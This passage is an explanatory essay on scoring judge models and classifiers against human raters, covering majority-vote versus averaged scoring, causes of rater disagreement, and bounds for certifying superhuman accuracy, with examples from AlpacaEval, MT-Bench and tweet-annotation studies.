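AlpacaEval, an older benchmark for chatbots, used this method to check its judge models. For each of about 650 instructions, four people chose between two answers, and each person was compared with the majority of the other three. People scored 65.7% on average, while a judge built on GPT-4 scored 69.2% against the same groups of three. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, uses the same procedure with four annotators.

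The AlpacaEval results also include a rule that always picks the longer answer. It scored 62.2%, only 3.5 points less than a person. Longer answers may often be better, but the developers think their raters had a strong bias towards length. Leave-one-out scoring can't correct for that, because the three remaining raters' votes have the same bias.

Removing one rater from a panel of three leaves two, who tie whenever they disagree. If a coin toss settles the ties, the label is no more accurate than one person's. In the worked example, both raters are right on 64% of items and disagree on another 32%, and the coin toss gives the right label for half of those. The label is therefore correct on 80% of items, the same as a single rater's.

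Researchers can drop the ties instead, but that leaves mostly easier items, so they must drop the same items for the model. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents ask for permission when they should, compared each of three annotators with the other two, using only the scenarios on which those two agreed. It reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the majority 73.4% of the time, just below the range of the human scores. But the model's figure seems to also cover harder scenarios, including those on which the annotators split two to one. On the 79 of 156 scenarios where all three annotators agreed, the model matched them 83.5% of the time. The comparison, which the paper presents only as exploratory, therefore probably makes the model look worse than it is.

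With enough labels per item, researchers can use one group of people to set the standard and a separate group to compare with the model. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, used the labels of ten raters as the standard and compared the model with groups of other raters. The model predicted the standard better than a group of three did. Resnick and colleagues later developed this kind of comparison into a general measure, rater equivalence, which is the size of the human panel that a model matches.

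### What a majority vote improves

Even when researchers score people and models fairly, they must decide whether a majority label is the right standard. The best argument for it is that voting cancels random mistakes. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, make independent mistakes and are each right more than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. If the voters are each wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

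| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Because majority labels are more accurate, they also bring the model's score closer to its true accuracy. The model with 90% accuracy scores 74% against individual raters and 81.7% against three-person majorities. Its lead over an outside rater grows from 6 points to 7.9. The lead is now (q − p)(2m − 1), which is the earlier formula with the majority's accuracy m in place of a single rater's in the second bracket.

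Scoring against a majority vote widens the gap between two models' scores, but it hardly makes the gap easier to detect with a limited number of items. Researchers who have three labels per item can also reduce noise by scoring a model against each rater and averaging the three scores. For independent raters who are right 80% of the time, the two methods need almost exactly the same number of items to show that one model is more accurate than another. The majority label does give a better estimate of how accurate each model is.

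The condition that raters are right more than half the time must hold for each item, not just on average. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the items, but 40% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer looks more convincing. One rater is then right on 84% of items. A panel of three raises this to 86.5%, but a very large panel lowers it to 80%, because it is right on all the easy items and wrong on all the misleading ones.

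A majority vote is also less reliable when the raters make the same mistakes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* prefers a simple majority to methods that estimate each voter's reliability, citing earlier studies in which the simple majority did better with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. That choice may be sensible, but if several of the eleven models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they will make the same mistake and the vote will count each repetition as independent support.

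### When opinion is split

Condorcet's theorem assumes that one answer is correct. Suppose instead that both answers to each question are accurate and raters choose the one they would rather read. For every pair of answers, 60% of people prefer one and 40% prefer the other. Nobody is wrong, and people in the majority on one pair may be in the minority on the next.

If 60% of people prefer one of two answers and a judge model always chooses that answer, the judge agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two people agree with each other 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The majority of a five-person panel chooses the more popular answer 68.3% of the time, so the judge matches the panel's majority at that rate. A person outside the panel matches it only 0.6 × 0.683 + 0.4 × 0.317 = 53.7% of the time.

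| Scored against | Model that always gives the majority view | Outside rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Majority of 5 | 68.3% | 53.7% | 14.6 points |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

The model beats every person in this example because it always gives the typical answer, not because it judges better. Some of that advantage is real if the aim is to please as many people as possible, since the model's choices suit 60% of people and a random person's choices suit 52%. But scoring against the majority label exaggerates the advantage, because with a very large panel the model gets a perfect score even though 40% of people disagree with it on every item. Leave-one-out scoring doesn't help here, because the comparison already uses outside raters.

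Something similar seems to happen with real judges in the AlpacaEval data. AlpacaEval ran its GPT-4 judge four times on each item and compared the majority of its answers with the majority of four human raters. The two majorities differed on 28.4% of items, almost as high as the 30.8% error of a single run, so most of the judge's disagreement with people was systematic. A person differed from the majority of the other three 34.3% of the time. The judge beat individual people even though it had consistent preferences that most of them did not share, because people differed from each other even more.

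*Beyond correlation* (2024) finds the same problem by grouping items according to how much people agree on them. When many labels are uncertain, a judge model can seem to match the human majority about as well as people match each other. But on items where people nearly all agree, the correlation between people is much higher than between people and the judge. The paper concludes that the apparent match is largely an artifact of noisy labels. Even random labels can look good on uncertain items. If two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but a random label always matches one of them.

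Nakamura and colleagues warn that labels that agree more often with the majority vote are not necessarily more accurate, since the majority may outvote a defensible reading. For example, whether a political speech frames climate change as a security threat can depend on how a coder understands the definition. If two coders read it one way and a third reads it another, scoring against the majority vote counts the third coder's reading as an error.

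### Two questions about the purpose of the labels

Resnick and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on what people will use the model for. They first ask whether each item has a correct answer. If it does, they ask whether all mistakes are equally harmful or mistakes on obvious items are worse.

Suppose 90% of a forum's moderators would remove one post and 60% would remove another. If breaking the rules is a matter of degree, the first post is a more serious violation. If the rules have a correct answer and both posts break them, the violations are equally real, but the first is easier to recognise. Even then, the forum's owners may think it worse to miss the more obvious one.

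If there is no correct answer, Resnick and colleagues use what they call the subjective utility model. It measures a model's value by the average benefit to the people its decisions affect, where each person benefits when the model's label matches their own. Let s(ℓ) be the share of people who would give an item the label ℓ. If the model gives the label c, its value on that item is

U = Σ s(ℓ) × score(c, ℓ)

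where the sum runs over all possible labels, and the score is, for example, 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

One randomly chosen rater is enough to give an unbiased estimate of U. The chance that this rater gives label ℓ is s(ℓ), so the model's expected score against the rater is exactly U. The estimate is noisy, but scoring the model against several raters separately and averaging the scores reduces the noise without adding bias.

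Scoring against a majority vote changes the probabilities in the formula. If 60% of people would label each item positive, a model that always answers "positive" has a value of 0.6. A three-person majority is positive 64.8% of the time and a five-person majority 68.3%, so the model's score rises above its value and approaches 1 as the panel grows. Resnick and colleagues summarise their advice as "average the scores, don't score against the average label".

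The bias can put two models in the wrong order. Suppose everyone prefers the more detailed answer to a third of the questions, and 70% of people prefer the shorter answer to the rest. One model always picks the detailed answer and another always picks the short one. The first agrees with people 53.3% of the time and the second 46.7%. Scored against three-person majorities, the first gets 47.7% and the second 52.3%, so the second seems better. The order reverses because a model that picks the short answer gets full credit when only two of the three people prefer it, and the third person's preference isn't counted.

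This argument is convincing as long as the raters represent the people whose opinions matter and their labels reflect what they think. If raters sometimes click the wrong button or don't read the answers, single labels reflect mistakes as well as opinions, and the estimate becomes biased. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Resnick and colleagues also recommend scoring against individual raters when a correct answer exists but mistakes on obvious items are worse. A hospital, for example, may face more liability for missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have seen than for missing one that 60% would have seen. If a share s of raters gives the correct label, a wrong answer lowers the model's score by s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1, which is 0.8 for the first tumour and 0.2 for the second. But the first mistake may not cost the hospital four times as much as the second. And if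 most radiologists would miss a tumour, 2s − 1 is negative, so missing it raises the model's score. Resnick and colleagues present this use as pragmatic, and the case for it is weaker than their argument for matters of opinion.

### When the correct answer is unavailable

In the remaining case, each item has a correct answer and every mistake does the same harm. For instance, a missed tumour harms a patient equally whether or not most doctors would have found it. Resnick and colleagues call this the objective utility model. Researchers should then score the model against the correct answers, which in medicine may come from a biopsy or later follow-up. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size is always reliable when researchers have only human labels.

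Rater errors create a noise ceiling, which can keep a classifier's score far below its real accuracy. In one invented example, a classifier is right on 99% of items, while raters are right on 80% of positive items and 70% of negative ones. The classifier scores about 74% against one rater and 88% against the majority vote of five. In the least noisy example, where kappa between raters is 0.82, it still scores only 94% against one rater, so a developer who requires 95% accuracy would reject it even though it meets the requirement.

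Human labels can also reverse the order of two classifiers, and a larger panel is not always safer. Another of their examples has three kinds of items:

| | Share of items | Raters who are right | Accuracy of classifier A | Accuracy of classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy positive items | 20% | 96% | 90% | 60% |
| Easy negative items | 40% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Hard positive items | 40% | 54% | 80% | 50% |

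Classifier A is right on 74% of items overall and classifier B on 64%. A scores higher than B against one rater (61.52% vs. 61.44%), which is the correct order, but lower than B against the majority of three raters (63.14% vs. 63.31%).

The paper acknowledges that the differences in its reversals are small, and this example doesn't show that one rater is a better standard than three. No realistic test could detect a lead of 0.08 points. The more serious problem is that a ten-point difference in accuracy almost disappears under both methods. Much of classifier A's advantage comes from hard items, where raters do little better than chance, so their labels give A hardly any credit for it. Even a panel of seven would put A ahead by only about 0.1 points.

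Resnick and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, because when nobody can observe a correct answer, the question is usually a matter of opinion. This is less reassuring for judge models that check facts, code or long chains of reasoning. Those answers are often right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, but checking them takes time and expertise, which is why developers ask raters or judge models in the first place. For these tasks, the most useful recommendation from Resnick and colleagues is to obtain correct answers for at least a sample of the items. A developer can pay experts to verify a few hundred answers even if verifying all of them would cost too much, and including hard items would show differences that are missed when scoring against ordinary raters' votes.

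## Noise, ambiguity and real differences of opinion in one number

The right way to score a model against people depends on why the people disagree. They may disagree for at least three reasons, and the question about cooked rice can illustrate each.

One rater may make a mistake at the end of a long shift. She overlooks that one of the answers allows two weeks in the refrigerator and picks it, but she would pick the other if she saw the same pair the next morning. When two answers are almost equally good, a change of mood can also change her choice.

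Raters may also disagree because the item or the instructions are unclear. A user who asks how long rice "keeps" may want to know how long it stays safe or how long it stays pleasant to eat. If one answer covers safety and the other covers texture, two careful raters can choose differently because they understood the question differently.

In other cases, raters disagree because they want different things. Suppose both answers are accurate, but one is a single sentence and the other adds advice on cooling and reheating. One rater prefers the short answer and another prefers the long one, and each would make the same choice again next month. Neither has made a mistake or misunderstood anything.

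### The same agreement from different causes

An agreement rate counts all three kinds of disagreement in the same way. If two raters agree on 75% of pairs of answers, any of these situations could be the cause:

| Situation | Agreement between two raters | Highest agreement a model could reach with a rater |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair has a correct answer, and every rater slips on 14.6% of pairs | 75% | 85.4% |
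| Half the pairs are clear, and the other half have two possible readings that divide people evenly | 75% | 75% |
| Tastes divide 85.4% to 14.6% on every pair, and nobody slips | 75% | 85.4% |

A judge model that also agrees with raters 75% of the time is as accurate as one rater in the first situation. In the second, it agrees with raters as often as any judge could. In the third, it shares the majority's taste as often as a randomly chosen person does. Correcting for chance doesn't distinguish the three situations, because kappa is 0.5 in all of them if the two labels are equally common.

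### The MT-Bench study

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), one of the first large comparisons of a judge model with people, has the same problem. The researchers collected answers from six chatbots to 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Fifty-eight raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. With ties excluded, raters agreed with each other 81% of the time on the initial questions, and GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 matches human preferences as well as people match each other's.

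If each pair has a correct answer and all mistakes are independent, the accuracy formula for that case makes the raters 89.4% accurate and GPT-4 94.5% accurate. GPT-4 would then make about half as many mistakes as a rater. But suppose the choices are purely a matter of taste, and 89.4% of people prefer the same answer in every pair. Then nobody makes mistakes, and GPT-4 picks the more popular answer in 94.5% of pairs. The arithmetic is the same in both cases:

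0.894² + 0.106² ≈ 0.81

0.945 × 0.894 + 0.055 × 0.106 ≈ 0.85

Replacing a rater with GPT-4 gives more accurate labels if the disagreements are errors. If they are differences in taste, the labels represent the majority more consistently, and the preferences of about a tenth of people mostly disappear from the data.

The disagreement probably reflects both mistakes and differences in taste. GPT-4's agreement with raters rose from 70% when two chatbots were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. People may make more mistakes on close pairs, but taste also matters more when neither answer is clearly worse.

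The study's design may also have caused some of the disagreement. The instructions asked raters to use the tie button sparingly, so raters who saw no real difference probably often picked a winner anyway. Counting ties lowers agreement to 63% between raters and 66% between GPT-4 and raters. On the follow-up questions, those figures are 67% and 66%, so GPT-4's small lead disappears.

Zheng and colleagues also estimate an upper bound for GPT-4 from how often individual raters match the majority, which is 90% when tie votes are excluded. Each rater's own vote counts towards that majority. With two or three votes per question, and an evenly split vote counted as half a match, this figure is always halfway between the raters' agreement with each other and 100%, which is 90.5% here. It would be the same whether raters disagreed because of slips, unclear questions or differences in taste, so it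 adds no information about the cause.

The study collected some data that could help. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases, and in 34% they wanted to change their own choice. That leaves 41% in which they accepted the explanation but kept their choice, and 25% in which they rejected it. The 41% are hard to explain as simple mistakes, because the raters considered both choices defensible.

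The 34% look more like slips that raters corrected once they saw what they had missed. But if all disagreement were random error, the accuracies above would imply the rater was wrong in 67% of disagreements with GPT-4, about twice the share that raters conceded. This is some evidence against the pure error explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because people may be reluctant to admit mistakes and the 34% probably includes disagreements about ties.

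Persuasion could also explain why raters changed their minds. They saw a fluent argument for GPT-4's choice and none for their own, and GPT-4 could argue for either side. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and said the first was more detailed and covered more topics. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it said the same about the other one. Its explanations could also be wrong. In a separate test with math questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt.

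A control group would help separate correction from persuasion. Researchers could show raters who agreed with GPT-4 an equally fluent argument for the other answer. If about a third of them also changed their minds, the 34% would be weak evidence of how often the raters had been wrong.

### Asking the same person twice

A more direct way to detect slips is to show raters some items again, after enough time for them to forget their first choice. Suppose every rater has a stable view of each item but sometimes slips when reporting it, and that slips are independent and equally common everywhere. Let S be self-agreement and A be agreement between different people. Two people with the same stable view agree as often as one person agrees with themselves, which is S. Two people with opposite views agree only when exactly one of them slips, which has probability 1 − S. If two randomly chosen people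 hold opposite stable views on an item with probability d, then

A = (1 − d)S + d(1 − S)

and therefore

d = (S − A) / (2S − 1)

If raters agree with themselves 90% of the time and with each other 75% of the time, d is 0.15 / 0.80, or about 19%. Two random raters would therefore disagree on roughly one item in five even if neither ever slipped. Self-agreement of 90% implies that a rater slips on 5.3% of items. Treating all disagreement between people as random error would raise that estimate to 14.6%.

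Both assumptions about slips can fail. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it, which raises self-agreement and makes slips look rarer than they are. Slips may also cluster on the items that divide people. Suppose raters never contradict themselves on half the items and agree with themselves 80% of the time on the other half. Overall self-agreement is still 90%, but if all the stable differences are on the less consistent half, the share of opposite views rises from 19% to 25%.

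Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, measured how often annotators agreed with themselves and with each other. Annotators labelled over 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages as negative, neutral or positive. About 15% of the tweets were labelled twice, either by the same annotator or by two different ones. The researchers also analysed several more specialised collections, including one of tweets about companies in the Dow Jones index.

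With three labels, two people who hold different stable views can also match by both slipping to the third label. If a slip is equally likely to produce either of the wrong labels, the formula becomes

d = (S − A) / (S − (1 − S)/2)

The last column of this table applies it to five of the collections:

| Tweets | Same person twice | Two different people | Estimated share of stable differences |
|---|---|---|---|
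| English | 78.2% | 67.5% | 16% |
| Dow Jones companies | 92.9% | 74.9% | 20% |
| Polish | 81.1% | 61.4% | 27% |
| Spanish | 57.6% | 45.1% | 34% |
| German | 81.4% | 49.7% | 44% |

The estimates are rough, because real slips seldom turn a negative label into a positive one, but they show how misleading agreement between people can be on its own. People agreed more often about the Dow Jones tweets than about the English ones, yet the estimated share of stable differences is slightly higher for the Dow Jones tweets. Annotators of the English tweets contradicted themselves about three times as often, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

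The Spanish and German tweets both had low agreement, but for different reasons. One annotator labelled over 95% of the Spanish tweets and, when the same tweet came up again, gave it a different label about 42% of the time. Mozetič and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of this work was wasted. Two annotators did over 90% of the German labelling, and both were far more consistent with themselves than with each other. Alpha was 0.59 for one annotator's repeated labels and 0.76 for the other's, but 0.34 between different annotators.

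The paper attributes the German result mainly to a difference in quality between the two annotators. They probably also understood the labels differently. They disagreed on about half of the German tweets, but one chose positive and the other negative in only 2.6% of cases. Almost all the disagreement was therefore about whether a tweet was neutral, and more precise instructions might have prevented much of it.

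The German case also shows the main limit of repeated ratings. They separate stable from unstable disagreement, but they don't show whether a stable disagreement comes from a difference in taste, a different reading of the instructions or a repeated mistake. For example, a rater who believes that rice is safe for two weeks will choose the wrong answer each time.

Self-agreement and agreement between people also need to be measured with the same people and similar items. In a collection of tweets with emojis, the annotators appeared to agree less with themselves (alpha 0.54) than with each other (0.60). The cause was the large number of repeated Spanish tweets. Without them, self-agreement rose to 0.72 and agreement between people stayed at 0.60.

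### Level, pattern and occasion noise

For scores on a scale, researchers can divide stable differences further. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, a book about inconsistency in professional judgment, distinguish three types. Level noise is a difference in how high or low people score overall, such as when one judge gives longer sentences than another for every crime. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. One judge may be harsh on fraud and lenient on theft, for instance, while another is the reverse. Occasion noise is variation in how the same person judges the same case at different times. The book treats it as the unstable part of pattern noise, but it is simpler here to keep the two separate:

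total variance = level variance + stable pattern variance + occasion variance

Suppose many raters score the same chatbot answers, and the variance of their scores for a given answer is 1.0. When raters score an answer a second time, the average squared difference from their first score is 0.6. Both scores contribute equally to that difference, so the occasion variance is half of it, 0.3. The level variance is the variance of the raters' average scores over a large set of answers, here 0.2. The remaining 0.5 is stable pattern variance. If each rater compares two answers instead of scoring them separately, the level variance mostly disappears, because a strict rater is equally strict with both answers.

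The book calls all three types noise because it is about organisations whose members should reach the same judgment. A defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is available, and an insurance quote should not depend on which employee calculates it. Kahneman and his co-authors accept that people may differ on matters of taste.

Whether pattern variance is noise depends on the task. A rater who consistently prefers short answers to simple questions and long answers to technical ones may be accurately reporting what suits her. If developers treat this as noise and average it away, they lose information about what different users want. But if raters are checking whether an answer about food safety is correct, a consistent preference for confident wording is a fault, even though it produces the same kind of variance. Level differences may not be noise either, since a rater who gives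 low scores to everything may just have higher standards.

This also affects the noise ceilings that researchers calculate from the spread between raters. Cumlin's method, for example, would count the whole 1.0 as noise, which is appropriate for predicting the average rating. A model that accounted for each rater's standards and preferences could predict individual scores much better, because only the 0.3 of occasion variance would be unpredictable.

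### Many raters for each item

When an item has only two or three labels, a single dissenting vote could be a mistake or the view of a large minority. Researchers who collect dozens of labels per item can see whether the votes scatter around one judgment or form separate clusters.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, used this approach for a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence states that a woman is on a beach, she is almost certainly outdoors, but nothing follows about her hair colour. They showed each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets to 50 people, who rated it on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

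If people share one judgment and differ only through noise, their ratings should form a single peak. For each pair of sentences, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest, a single normal distribution and a mixture that could use several. For most pairs, the two models predicted the ten set-aside ratings about equally well. Where they differed, the mixture was nearly always better, so the extra peaks were not just an accident of whose ratings were used for fitting. The disagreements also persisted when the researchers changed how much context people saw.

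This is good evidence that not all disagreement comes from random slips, but it has two weaknesses. First, a mixture of two normal distributions can fit the ratings better than one even when there aren't two opinions. If most people agree that a sentence is almost certainly true, their ratings will pile up at one end of the slider with a tail towards the middle, and the mixture will fit that shape better. Second, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski kept the instructions brief to study people's natural inferences, so some clusters may reflect different ideas of how strict to be, which more detailed instructions could have settled.

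Information about the raters can help explain clusters. Suppose half the raters are from one country and half from another, and overall agreement is 75%. If raters from the same country agree 85% of the time and raters from different countries agree 65% of the time, random slips cannot explain the gap, because they would affect both figures equally. The two groups may have different values, or they may understand a word in the instructions differently. Even if there is no gap, raters may have stable differences unrelated to country, such as a preference for short answers that is equally common in both.

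### Why people prefer different answers

Researchers can read the items to find out what people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for two datasets used to train reward models. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs. People preferred different answers, with at least one preference more than slight, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

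They then examined samples of these pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could belong to more than one:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is longer | 38% | 44% |
| Different formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste, for example in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
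| Different technical level | 10% | 10% |

The other four categories concern refusals to answer. In an example of an unclear prompt, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes the server, and the other displays a command line and waits for input. In an example of differing taste, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long.

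Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, because they found that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of them. That may be right, but their evidence doesn't fully support it. They inferred the causes from the answers instead of asking the raters for their reasons, and agreed with one another on the causes only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.59. They also studied only pairs of answers that raters disagreed on. Many pairs that people agree on probably also differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. Since nobody rated the same pair twice, the researchers also can't rule out that some raters would have changed their minds.

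Written reasons from the raters would help with the first problem. If a rater writes that she wanted a quick answer, that suggests a difference in taste, but if she praises a fact that isn't in the answer, that suggests a mistake. These reasons are not fully reliable, because people often invent a justification after they have chosen.

Using a model to identify the contested items would be cheaper than collecting extra human labels, but Zhang and colleagues found that current methods did this badly. A judge model with a widely used prompt picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where people were divided (73.8%) as in pairs where they agreed on one (73.1%). The researchers also tested whether a small difference between a standard reward model's scores for two answers was a sign that people disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these models scored between 0.40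 and 0.49. New reward models that predict a range of opinions instead of a single number scored between 0.58 and 0.65, which is better than guessing but not good enough to replace extra human labels.

A classifier's own uncertainty is also a poor guide to how much people disagree about an item. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. They compared how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences with several measures of how difficult the pair was for models. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.44 for pairs based on image captions, and between −0.02 and 0.25 for more varied texts.

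Developers sometimes avoid the problem by deleting contested items. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out examples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for their analysis. Deleting such items raises measured human agreement without making raters more careful or changing their opinions.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Most studies make raters choose a single label, even if they think two would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this forced choice itself creates variation. Suppose half the raters label a comment as toxic and half do not. Each half may be sure of its answer, or everyone may think both labels are defensible and pick one at random. In either case, two raters agree half the time. But if raters can select every label they consider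 reasonable, the two halves will still disagree in the first case, while in the second everyone will select both labels and agree.

Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with the equation

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives, for each possible set of labels, the share of raters who would accept that set if they were careful. The matrix E adds errors, such as overlooking a reasonable label. The matrix F describes how raters who accept several labels choose one of them. O is the resulting distribution of single labels.

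For example, suppose that 30% of raters would accept only "toxic" as the label for a comment, 30% only "not toxic" and 40% either. A quarter of the last group overlook "toxic", so they choose "not toxic". This leaves 30% of all raters who consider both labels, and a third of them choose "toxic". So 40% of raters choose "toxic" and 60% choose "not toxic". Researchers who have only these labels can't distinguish this case from one in which 40% of raters are certain that the comment is toxic, 60% are certain that it isn't, and nobody makes a mistake.

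The same problem affects comparisons with a judge model. In this example, two raters agree 52% of the time. If a judge had the same mixture of views as careful raters but always chose "toxic" when it considered both labels reasonable, it would choose "toxic" 70% of the time and agree with a rater only 46% of the time. It would score below human level on the usual comparison, although apart from the raters' errors it differs from them only in how it handles doubtful cases.

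Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect by using five commercial language models to judge the toxicity of comments. The model chosen using the usual validation methods performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allows a comment to have several reasonable labels. It is uncertain how far this applies to other tasks. The second method assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve doubtful cases in the same way, which the German Twitter annotators may not have done. Most existing datasets also contain only forced choices, so to find out, researchers would need to assume how people resolved their doubts or collect new ratings.

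New ratings need not be expensive. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select several labels, or giving them a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A tie button can serve the same purpose when raters compare two answers, as long as the instructions don't discourage them from using it.

Researchers can also rewrite unclear instructions and have people label a sample of the items again. If the new instructions explain that "keeps" means "stays safe to eat" and people then mostly agree, the disagreement probably came from the wording. However, instructions can hide differences in taste. If researchers tell everyone to choose the shorter answer, agreement will rise to almost 100%, even though some people will still prefer the longer one.

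## Can human labels show that a model judges better than people?

If raters and a judge model make independent mistakes, a judge that agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other must be more accurate than the raters. Real mistakes are seldom independent, so a proof that a model outperforms people has to hold even when mistakes are somewhat dependent. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023; first released in 2021) is the most explicit attempt at such a proof.

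Their method is for tasks in which every item has exactly one correct label, even if nobody knows what it is. They use human labels alone to calculate the highest accuracy the average rater could have and the lowest accuracy the model could have. If the model's minimum is above the average rater's maximum, they certify the model as superhuman, which means only that it is more accurate than the average rater. An expert, or the same raters voting as a panel, could still be more accurate than the model.

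### The two bounds

The upper bound starts with two raters who are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the items. They agree whenever both are right, and they may also agree on a wrong label, so their agreement is at least the probability that both are right. Xu and colleagues then assume that if one rater is right about an item, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible because some items are easy for everyone. It follows that both raters are right on at least p₁ × p₂ of the items, and so

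agreement between two raters ≥ p₁ × p₂

Averaging this over all pairs of raters, and counting each rater as agreeing perfectly with themselves, gives

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

Pairing raters with themselves makes the bound loose when the panel is small. If three raters agree with each other 81% of the time, their average agreement including self-pairs is 87.3%, and the bound is 93.5%. Leaving out the self-pairs gives √0.81 = 90%. Xu and colleagues mostly use this tighter bound, but it can fail if raters differ in skill. For example, if one of two raters is always right and the other is right 60% of the time, they agree on 60% of items. The tighter bound is then 77.5%, below their average accuracy of 80%. This problem shrinks as the panel grows.

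For the lower bound, the researchers compare the model with the panel's majority label. When the majority label is right, matching it and being right are the same thing. The model's accuracy q can therefore differ from its agreement with the majority label, L, only on items where the panel is wrong. Let e be the share of such items. On those items, let r be how often the model is right and s how often it repeats the panel's mistake. Then

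q = L + e(r − s)

The second assumption is that when the panel is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong label. This makes r at least as large as s, so the model's accuracy is at least L. A larger panel usually tightens the bound because its majority label is wrong less often.

The rule is to certify the model if L is greater than the upper bound U. Both figures come from a limited number of items, N, so Xu and colleagues also calculate a confidence score:

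S = 1 − exp(−2Nt₁²) − exp(−2Nt₂²), where L − t₂ = √(U² + t₁)

The gap between L and U is the sum of two allowances, t₁ for error in the human figure and t₂ for error in the model's figure.

### The original tests

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. They generated 100 images containing 20 to 40 coloured objects each and asked ten crowd workers to name the most common colour. For the second task, ten workers named the most common shape in another 100 images. The average worker was right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. For each task, the researchers trained a strong detection model on 512 generated images and a weak one on 128, then counted the objects each model detected.

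Both assumptions held. Workers were slightly more likely to be right when another worker was right (85.0% on colours and 58.6% on shapes). When the panel got a colour wrong, both models were always right. When it got a shape wrong, the strong model was right 89.5% of the time and the weak one 57.9%. These percentages suggest the panel was wrong on only 19 shape images, which would mean the weak model was right on 11 of them. The strong model passed the upper bound once the panel had more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes.

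The researchers then applied the rule to three language benchmarks for which there is no independent record of the correct answers. The task in SST-2 is to classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and SST-5 uses five levels instead of two. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Benchmark | Upper bound for raters, without self-pairs | Upper bound, with self-pairs | Best model | The model's agreement with the combined label |
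|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.9% | 96.0% | StructBERT | 97.1% |
| SST-5 | 66.0% | 79.0% | RoBERTa with self-explaining layers | 59.1% |
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | SemBERT | 91.9% |

By this rule, small language models from around 2020 were already superhuman on two of the three tasks. With the tighter upper bound, SemBERT's confidence score was above 0.999 on 10,000 items. StructBERT's was only 0.47 or 0.62 on 1,821 items, depending on how the researchers divided the gap. With self-pairs included, SemBERT's score is about 0.58 under the simpler of their two calculations.

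The confidence score accounts only for chance variation in which items the researchers tested. It also depends on both assumptions being true, so a score of 0.999 doesn't mean that the model has a 99.9% chance of being superhuman.

### When the panel and the model are wrong together

Suppose each question has two possible answers. On 80% of the questions, each rater is right 95% of the time. On the other 20%, the wrong answer looks better, perhaps because it has tidy headings, and 70% of raters choose it. Given the type of question, raters choose independently. The average rater is right on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82% of questions, and two raters agree on

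0.8 × (0.95² + 0.05²) + 0.2 × (0.3² + 0.7²) = 84%

The tighter upper bound is therefore √0.84, or about 92%. One model always gives the answer most people would choose, and another is always right.

| | Average rater | Model that gives the majority view | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with one rater | 84% | 90% | 82% |
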